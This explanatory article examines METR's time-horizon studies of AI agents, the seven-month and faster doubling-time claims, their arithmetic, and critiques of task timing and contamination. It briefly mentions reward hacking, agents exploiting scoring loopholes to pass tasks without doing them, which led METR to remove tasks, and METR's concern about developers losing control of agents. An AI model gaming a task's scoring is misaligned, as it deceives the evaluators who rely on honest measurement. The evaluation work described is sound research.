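# Doubling times of AI capabilities and the forecast of superhuman performance by 2030

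## The claim of a fixed doubling time and the terms it uses

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write prose and code or, with suitable tools, operate a computer. Since 2025, journalists, investors and forecasters have often claimed that the capabilities of these models double about every seven months, and that AI will therefore outperform humans at complex intellectual work by about 2030.

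The seven-month figure comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which published a study in March 2025 of how long a task AI systems can complete. The claim spread that summer through an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, still available as a repost, Telkom University's *Large language models are improving exponentially* (2025). Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025) shortened the finding to models' "abilities", and by February 2026 Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) was telling listeners that AI was getting twice as good about every seven months. These descriptions are much broader than what METR measured, which was a length of time on tasks that come mostly from software engineering.

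The two sentences contain four assertions, and any of them could be false while the others hold:

- There is a quantity that doubles. For METR it is the length of tasks; in the popular versions it has become "capability".
- The quantity grows at a constant rate.
- The rate will stay the same until 2030.
- Once the quantity is large enough, AI can do the intellectual work of skilled people.

METR projected that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month, if its results carry over to real software work. This is a narrower claim than the popular extrapolation. Second Thoughts' 2025 essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to readers who took it for a forecast of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could replace most workers. The essay argued, among other things, that AI could improve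 quickly at programming and slowly at other work, just as manufactured products tend to become cheaper predictably as production grows, but transistors have done so much faster than wind turbines. In that case, a doubling time for one kind of task would not show when AI will master the rest.

### Why test scores cannot keep doubling

Developers usually report progress as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which they compare models. The score is the share of problems solved, so it cannot exceed 100%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose through nearly that whole range in fourteen months. At the launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Manifold's *What will be the best performance on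 FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market page from the day of the announcement, gives 6.25%, for OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 QbitAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Epoch AI had by then published a corrected set of 43 problems, so the last score is not quite comparable with the earlier ones.

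OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems Epoch AI had held back and only 25% of those OpenAI could see.

A score of 6.25% can double only four times, to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%. The first and last scores in this record give a doubling time of a little over three months, which would put the score at about 195% at the end of 2026, above the maximum of 100%.

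Instead, the test reaches saturation, where the best models score too high for it to distinguish them. The page *FrontierMath Tier 4* on LLM Reference, a site that collects published results, lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in an Epoch AI run from 29 September 2026. On a set of 43 problems, the gap between 97.6% and 100% is a single problem. The highest meaningful score can also be below 100%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how scores changed on MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which is nearly one doubling. A second doubling would have exceeded 100%, and later models bunched between 88% and 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

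Researchers respond to saturation by building a harder test, and scores start again near the bottom. When Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, appeared in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%. Nobody can say how that compares with 90% on MMLU, so plotting a long-term trend requires a scale that stays the same when the tests change.

### Task length as a scale, and METR as its author

METR rates tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them, a figure called the human baseline. Models attempt the same tasks running as agents, with tools and a control loop that lets them act over many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, which is 50% for the 50% horizon and 80% for the 80% horizon. Task length is measured in human time, so a model with a three-hour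 horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

Ratios are meaningful on this scale because a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, whichever test it came from. GPT-2, from 2019, managed tasks of about two seconds, and GPT-5, from August 2025, managed tasks of about three hours. Lee divides three hours by two seconds and gets a factor of 5,400. A task that takes 5,400 times as long is not necessarily 5,400 times as hard, and Lee puts the word "harder" in quotation marks.

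Time has no upper limit, but any task suite (the fixed collection of tasks on which METR compares models) has a longest task. In early 2026 that was about 30 hours. As a model begins to solve the longest tasks, its measured horizon becomes less precise, whereas a percentage score would stop at a maximum. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the data) ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated". Longer tasks are expensive. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one human baseline for a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's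 update of November 2026 adds much longer tasks, but with estimated human times.

METR (pronounced "meter") stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. The organisation split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 and had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. Its co-founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked on safety at OpenAI. METR says it studies the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its president, Chris Painter, told The New York Times that runaway progress would most likely come through the automation of AI research. This partly explains why the suite consists of programming and AI research tasks rather than tasks suited to forecasting the labour market.

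METR is funded by donations, including grants through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies give it large amounts of free computing access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a more serious concern, that METR cannot act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. This concern applies most to METR's work inside companies, where those companies decide what outsiders see. The time-horizon chart covers models that the public can also use, so others can at least test them.

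### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time T is the stretch in which that factor is two. If the quantity starts at N0, its value after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of doublings in the period. With a doubling time of seven months, a year holds 12/7, or 1.71, doublings, which gives growth by a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3. Reports in 2026 put the more recent pace higher. The Star gave a doubling time of three to four months, and the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gave tenfold growth a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 months. Over the five years from 2025 to 2030, these small differences in T lead to very large differences in total growth.

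| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Doublings in five years | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 8.6 | about 380-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 15 | about 33,000-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 16.7 | about 104,000-fold |

The best model in METR's study of March 2025 had a horizon of roughly 50 minutes. If that horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches about 317 hours after five years, or eight working weeks. If it doubles every four months, it reaches some 27,000 hours, which is more than 13 years of full-time work. People who speak of "the METR trend" without giving a doubling time may therefore mean either forecast.

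The formula also gives the time until the quantity reaches a target N, which is T × log2(N/N0), where log2(N/N0) is the number of doublings needed to get from N0 to N. Going from 50 minutes to a month of work, or 160 hours, is a 192-fold increase, which takes 7.6 doublings. This would take about four and a half years if each doubling takes seven months, in line with METR's "within five years", or two and a half years if each takes four months.

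If METR had put every horizon too high by a factor of two, each forecast date would slip by one doubling time, whereas an error in T would stretch or shrink the whole schedule. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human baselines included and found that it mostly affects the horizons rather than the doubling time. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months on the seven-month trend. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Even so, changing a seven-month doubling time by up to 10% in either direction gives five-year growth of between about 220-fold and 740-fold.

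ErnestScribbler points out a gap in this reassurance. An error changes the doubling time if it grows with task length, though not if it is equally large for short and long tasks. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the trend is wrong. METR has not published the data needed to test this.

### Straight lines, curves and ceilings

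Charts of time horizons normally have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from one minute to ten is as high as the step from ten hours to a hundred. Exponential growth is a straight line on such a chart, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. On a linear axis, the same data would stay near zero for years and then rise sharply at the right-hand edge, whatever the doubling time.

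Other kinds of growth curve on a logarithmic axis. Linear growth, which adds the same amount in each period (one hour, two, three, four), flattens out. Superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, curves upwards. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, five years contain more than eighteen doublings, compared with 8.6 at a constant seven months. The doubling times (7 + 6.3 + 5.67 and so on) add up to only 70 months, so the quantity would mathematically become infinite in under six years. No real quantity does this, so anyone who uses such a curve has to say where it stops applying.

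S-shaped growth begins like an exponential and levels off below a ceiling. In the standard form, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling. Forecasters would find the slowdown hard to detect early. At a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time is only 11% longer than at the start, a difference about as large as ErnestScribbler's changes of method could produce. At half the ceiling, it is twice as long. A steady doubling time up to today is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling lies a few doublings ahead. The usual precedent for the METR chart is Gordon Moore's observation that the density of components on a chip kept doubling at regular intervals. That pattern held for more than 50 years, but this was known only afterwards.

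The same data can contain both an S-curve and an exponential. The success rate on a fixed set of tasks has to follow something like an S-curve because it starts near zero and ends near 100%, as it did on FrontierMath. MIT FutureTech, in *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), took METR's findings as evidence for such surges, in which models go from almost never to almost always succeeding within a few years. The time horizon follows the halfway point of these surges as it moves to longer tasks, and it can keep growing exponentially while one test after another saturates.

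The drop from seven months to about four is hard to reconcile with a fixed doubling time. It could be the start of superexponential growth, a single switch from one steady rate to a faster one, or a temporary spurt. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that it is a temporary spurt and that the pace should fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's first hint of a faster pace came from six data points, which are too few to rule out any of the three explanations.

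### The reach of the chart

METR's chart has spread unusually widely for a research chart. It reached the Financial Times within weeks of publication, as Marcus noted with some irritation in *The latest AI scaling graph*. A year later The Star described it as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, said that OpenAI and Anthropic fought to outdo each other's scores, and called it perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart was holding up the world's stock markets. That last claim is rhetorical. Companies also had other reasons to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and nobody has isolated the chart's share. Its influence on public debate is easier to establish, because even critics acknowledge it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, counts it among the clearest ways people have conveyed that AI grows exponentially, then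 argues that real work lags far behind. METR's staff have tried to temper the enthusiasm. Sydney Von Arx, one of its researchers, said that people were "reading too much into the graph", a remark the journalist Derek Thompson quotes in his own list of myths about it.

There is less evidence that policymakers use the doubling time, and most of it concerns their ties to METR. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office under a paid contract and works with the British AI Security Institute. It also belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force and to an AI safety consortium at NIST, the American standards agency. Officials at these bodies can consult METR's researchers, but these ties don't show that any government has based a rule or a budget on the doubling time.

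## METR's 2025 study and the seven-month doubling

The seven-month doubling time comes from the slope of a straight line through about a dozen language models released between 2019 and early 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on a suite of 170 tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, reduced each model's results to a time horizon and plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. Every step required judgement calls, some of which affect the doubling time far more than others.

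### The tasks

The suite combines three collections. SWAA ("software atomic actions") has 66 questions that take a person between one and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and one of the files is called "credentials.txt".

HCAST supplies 97 longer tasks in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people from one minute to about 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent gets data in one format and some converted examples. It has to work out the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them.

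The other seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. In one, METR scrambled a language model's embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent words), and the agent has to recover as much of the model's performance as it can.

All the tasks are self-contained, and a program scores the result. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the study, said it concentrated on software partly because software tasks can be scored automatically, while no program can reliably judge a short story. He also accepted the common objection that AI developers concentrate on software too, so the results may overstate what models can do in other fields.

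The short questions were a late addition that allowed the chart to go back to 2019. According to Rein, West drew the first graph in December 2024 using only that year's models, and it showed a doubling time of four months. The researchers then tried nine models from 2023 and 2024 and got about six months, with very wide error bars. They wanted a longer record, but GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, so they wrote SWAA, a set of questions short enough for the oldest models to score above zero. To avoid tailoring the questions to the models, they wrote the first 71 without running any model on them, then dropped those that more than one person failed.

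### Timing people

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating the other contractors' times. METR's own employees did the SWAA questions in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, too much to time a two-second task accurately.

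People made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 succeeded. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. When several people finished an HCAST task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75. One of the study's main authors estimated in a later note, METR (2026), that ordinary averages would have made the averaged times about 25% longer. Nobody finished 21 of the HCAST tasks under the proper conditions, so the researchers estimated their lengths. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who spent seven to nine hours on it.

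Rein defended leaving out failed attempts on the grounds that a failure often reveals little about the task, for instance when a contractor has never used the tool it requires. The pay scheme also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up on a task and move on to a more promising one. But if only the quickest people finish a hard task, its recorded length is too short. This affects long tasks most, because on many of them fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

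Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, as they would for a model. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. On the seven-month trend, the best models would have passed 1.5 hours within seven months. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low because the pay scheme caused so many of the failures, and they don't use it to claim that AI has caught up with people.

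Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised a different worry. Someone who knows calculus may solve a simple differential equation about as quickly as someone else multiplies two two-digit numbers by hand, but far fewer people can solve the equation. If METR only times people who can do a task, it misses this kind of difficulty. Rein replied that METR wants to leave it out. Other tests already measure expertise, and models do very well on some of them while still failing at mundane jobs that take many steps. He hopes task length comes closer to measuring the number of actions a task requires, though he called the idea "mushy".

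### Running the agents

METR runs each model inside a scaffold, the program that supplies an agent's tools and control loop. The scaffold gives the model the task, runs the Python code or system command that the model writes, and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Most models got the same simple scaffold, but OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 seemed to use tools poorly, so METR gave them different ones. The scaffold for o1 collected six possible commands at each step, had the model rate them, and ran the one with the highest rating. GPT-2 cannot take in enough text to work in a scaffold. METR gave it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task because the much stronger GPT-3 scored zero on them.

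Each agent made about eight attempts at each task, and each attempt was scored as a success or a failure. On tasks with graded scores, an agent had to reach a threshold that represented human performance and got no credit for partial progress. This rule hurt agents most on RE-Bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, succeeded in all of its SWAA attempts and 58% of its HCAST attempts, but only 4% of its RE-Bench attempts. When the authors counted partial scores instead, its time horizon rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They thought this overstated the model's ability, since getting half the points on a task is easier than matching a person on it half the time.

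### From success rates to a horizon

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which here falls from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half.

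The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β was close to 1 and h was 59 minutes, the task length at which its odds of success are even. On a task that takes people four hours, or 240 minutes, the odds are therefore about 59/240, or one to four, which is a success rate of 20%.

Task length predicts success well but leaves a good deal unexplained. Across all the models together, the logarithm of the time a task takes humans accounts for about 83% of the variation in success rates. A model can also consistently succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed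 results on the rest.

Some tasks in the suite are variations on one another, such as crosswords of different sizes. Kwa and colleagues gave each task in a family of n such tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that large families would not dominate the curve. They also used regularization, which keeps fitted values from becoming too extreme. METR (2026) later found a mistake in the regularization. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which flattened the trend slightly. With a seven-month doubling time, a 20% drop in the horizon equals a little over two months of progress.

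### The line through the models

The last step is an ordinary linear regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the release date, using only models that were at the frontier when they came out. In the first version of the paper, the fitted horizon doubles every 212 days, or about seven months. A later version that includes newer models, such as OpenAI's o3, gives 207 days.

A rough calculation from two models supports the seven-month doubling time. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. That is nearly an 1,800-fold increase, or 10.8 doublings in 72 months, which is one every 6.7 months.

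The 95% confidence interval for the 212-day figure is 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated it with a bootstrap, repeating the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of the data. For each resample, they redrew the task families, the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. Over five years, a doubling time of 171 days gives growth of about 1,600-fold, whereas 249 days gives about 160-fold.

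METR is more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If the suite contains too many easy ones, every model's horizon comes out too high, which raises the trend line without making it much steeper.

METR also tried fitting other curves. An exponential trend fits the horizons with an R² of at least 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Linear growth fits poorly, and so does hyperbolic growth, which speeds up until it becomes infinite on a particular date. METR decided against more flexible curves because a dozen models are too few to estimate more than two parameters reliably, and because there was no sign of a slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

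These comparisons rule out linear growth but are much weaker evidence for a constant doubling time. When values span a factor of more than a thousand, a straight line on a log scale can fit very well even if the true trend bends somewhat. METR noted that models from 2024 and early 2025 lay above the line, but said it could not distinguish this from noise.

### The authors' own checks

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the trend depends on how tidy their tasks were. They listed 16 ways real work tends to be messier, such as an environment that changes while the agent is working, a mistake the agent cannot undo, or a goal the instructions do not fully spell out. Each HCAST and RE-Bench task got one point for every item that applied. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas the authors thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

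Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly 8%. But agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the suite as on the cleaner half. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

That is good evidence about mild messiness, but it cannot show whether agents improve as quickly on work that would score 12, because the suite contains no such tasks. People also disagree about what counts as messy. Rein mentioned a colleague who would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them all and the instructions tell the agent what to do.

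In a small METR experiment, a change that made a task longer for people also made it easier for the model. The task was to search a folder for a fact from a particular report. METR gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the instructions. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the instructions, which did not match the file's name, and then guessed. Without a name to look for, it searched more widely.

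The second check used SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test built from real problems in open-source software. The doubling time on this test was around 70 days for models from late 2023 through 2024, compared with 104 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference to the human times for SWE-bench Verified, which were not recorded but estimated by people who sorted the tasks into broad ranges. METR had contractors do four tasks from the range "under 15 minutes", and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. METR also tested two longer tasks, for which the estimates were about right.

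If the easy tasks take much longer than labeled, then the measured horizons of weak models, which solve mainly easy tasks, are far too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and over six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. The horizon therefore grew about 62-fold between the two models on SWE-bench Verified, but only sixfold on METR's tasks. METR's explanation is based on only six tasks, but the example shows that a timing error can strongly distort the doubling time when it affects short and long tasks differently.

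For the third check, METR took five recent issues (bugs to fix or features to add) from one of its own code repositories and split one of them in two. For four of the resulting tasks, it had completion times from both the employees who maintain the code and contractors who had never seen it. The maintainers then rated the contractors' solutions from 0 to 1, with 1 for code they could use unchanged.

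| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Rating of the contractor's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents' success rates were roughly what one would predict from their time horizons using the contractors' times, and much lower than one would predict using the maintainers' times. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, since an employee who knows the project would finish it much faster.

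### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

If every measured horizon is too high by a factor of c, each forecast date should be T × log2(c) later, where T is the doubling time. Errors that vary with task length change the slope of the trend line, and therefore T.

In one example, Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

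The comparison with maintainers looks less dramatic in these terms. If horizons would be 5 to 18 times shorter when measured in maintainers' time, and this ratio is the same for short and long tasks, every date on the seven-month trend would be 16 to 29 months later. Even an error of a factor of ten, which METR mentions as a possibility, would delay the dates by less than two years. Such an error matters a great deal when assessing what today's models can do, but much less when forecasting the 2030s.

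If the error in recorded task times grows with task length, its effect on the doubling time depends on the range of lengths. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose the shortest recorded times are right and the longest are five times too long, with the error growing steadily in between. The true span is then a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings. The models covered it in the same number of years, so the doubling time would be 8.5 months instead of seven. If the longest times were 18 times too long, it would be just over 10 months.

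### What the critics attack

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, an article in the online publication Transformer, is the most sweeping attack on the study. It criticizes the tasks' realism, the choice of people whose times METR used, and the way METR paid them, and it concludes that the results tell us nothing meaningful. When a reader replied that the graph must contain some information, Witkin answered in the comments that "the proper update is zero", but granted that the study is decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering, which hardly anyone doubts.

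METR gave Transformer no comment before publication. The January 2026 note responds to criticism of the study in general and does not mention the article. Its author also believes that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw unsupported conclusions from them. But the author defends the slope as one of the most important numbers in the study, unlike the exact horizon of any particular model.

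Witkin's complaint about realism mainly concerns the length of models' time horizons rather than their doubling time. The article takes its list of unrealistic features from the METR paper, including automatic scoring, the absence of other agents and the small number of tasks in which a single mistake means failure. It also notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and suggests that this should have been the headline result. Every model's horizon would be shorter on such tasks. The doubling time would be longer only if models also improved more slowly on them, and METR found no sign of this within the limited range of messiness it could test.

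The more serious criticism is of the human times. Witkin points out that METR recruited its contractors mostly through its employees' professional networks, had only about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour. Only the fastest person on a task earned the speed bonus, so most contractors earned more by working slowly. The maintainers were much faster, which suggests that the recorded times are too long, and METR accepts that they probably are.

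In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the pseudonymous abstractapplic (2025) thinks that at least some of the human completion times are too short, observing that contractors could drop tasks that were going badly and mostly had to stop after eight hours. An average over the successful attempts therefore leaves out the slow ones, especially on difficult tasks. The two criticisms concern different sources of error, so both can be right, but they push the estimated time horizon in opposite directions.

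Witkin argues that such errors must differ between tasks, in response to a possible objection that they would shift the trend line without changing its slope. An expert might finish a supposedly long task in a fraction of the recorded time, whereas a very short task leaves little room to be faster. Correcting the times would then reduce the long ones more than the short ones and lengthen the doubling time, as in the calculation above.

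The argument is sound in itself, but some of the article's evidence points the other way. Witkin cites METR's finding that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead is roughly fixed, so it inflates the measured times of short HCAST tasks by a larger proportion than those of long ones. In the maintainer comparison, too, the contractors were 14 to 18 times slower on the five-minute jobs but only about five or six times slower on the 20-minute one, although that solution was unfinished. Correcting errors of this kind, or accounting for the slow attempts that dropped out, would widen the range of task lengths and shorten the doubling time. Four comparisons are far too few to settle the direction of the bias, but they don't support the claim that the trend is too steep.

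The slope could still be too steep because the task suites were timed differently. METR employees timed the SWAA questions with almost no overhead, while people unfamiliar with the material timed the HCAST tasks. The oldest models' horizons come from SWAA and the newer models' from HCAST, so inflated HCAST times would lift the newer models relative to the old ones. Using only HCAST and RE-Bench and only models from 2023 onwards, METR found a doubling time of 191 days in the first version of the paper and 172 days in the later one. Both are slightly shorter than the figure for the whole period, so the mixture of suites probably does not explain the steep trend.

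Witkin is also right that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times, because the bootstrap treats those times as fixed. This matters little for the slope. When Kwa and colleagues added random noise to the times, the result hardly changed, since random errors largely cancel out over so many tasks. ErnestScribbler's rerun gave a similar result. Adding random noise doesn't test for a bias that all of METR's contractors share, but a shared bias would mostly affect the level of the trend, not its slope.

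Contamination is harder to assess. Models may have seen some of the answers in their training data, and Witkin reports that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. The study used only some of these tasks, from 46 families. Witkin could identify 35 of the families, of which 11 have public solutions and another 10 have public tasks without solutions. If all models benefited equally, contamination would raise their measured time horizons without making the trend steeper. If newer models have memorised more of the answers than older ones, it would do both, and Witkin has no measurement that shows which happened. METR keeps most of its tasks private to limit contamination. The issues from its own repository were not in any training data, and models did about as well on them as expected from their horizons, but five issues can only rule out a very large effect.

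METR's note responds to the concern about uneven errors by arguing that even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. The calculation above supports this for moderate errors, since a fivefold exaggeration at the top of the scale lengthens the doubling time from seven months to eight and a half. The same argument applies to GPT-2, whose horizon might be anywhere between half a second and three seconds. A line through only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give a doubling time of 5.6 months if GPT-2's horizon is half a second and 7.1 months if it is three seconds. The full regression changes less because it also uses the models in between.

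But this defence applies only to the trend over the whole period. There are just three doublings between one hour and eight hours. If the one-hour tasks are the right length but the eight-hour tasks really take 96 minutes, the apparently rapid progress through that range amounts to less than one doubling. The note includes a version of this warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. Most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

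abstractapplic's experience shows how such an error could arise. Nobody successfully completed the task that abstractapplic had written for METR, so the estimate of its length relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester. abstractapplic had recruited this playtester, and METR paid both of them more if the number was higher. The post insists that the report was honest and still advises against trusting the estimates.

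This end of the scale also has very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 between one and four hours long, the range through which the best models' horizons moved in 2025. Thomas Kwa told abstractapplic in a reply that METR had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive and it had already spent more than $150,000. The full set was enough to measure a slope over six years, but a claim about the pace within a single year depends heavily on those 14 tasks and on how long METR thinks they take.

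## METR's 2026 measurements and the faster doubling

METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. On the new version, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These two shorter figures are METR's main evidence that progress has sped up, but both depend heavily on which models and tasks are included.

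### What TH1.1 changed

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The new tasks all come from HCAST. METR left them out of the 2025 study, but they later passed its quality checks. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes for reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring to pass a task without doing it. METR also changed the human completion time for 26 of the revised tasks.

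The additional long tasks made the horizon estimates for strong models more precise. On the old suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an upper limit of over 20 hours that METR called likely noise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On TH1.1, its horizon is 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an upper limit of about 12 hours.

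But METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 in the old suite. The times for the rest are estimates. METR calculates its confidence intervals as if every task length were correct, so the intervals can become narrower while the lengths become less certain.

METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes under Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. On the new suite, three models had nearly the same horizons with either system. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the new tasks and from random variation between runs.

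### Why the starting year matters

METR made new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold, so METR kept their old values and combined them with the new ones to calculate a trend since 2019.

| Models released since | Doubling time on the old suite | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Growth in one year on TH1.1 |
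|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

On both suites, the doubling time gets shorter with each later starting year, so the horizon has not grown at a constant rate. The line since 2019 is fitted to GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well as the newest models, so it averages a slow period with a fast one. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports tenfold yearly growth, a rate between those in the last two rows, and puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year.

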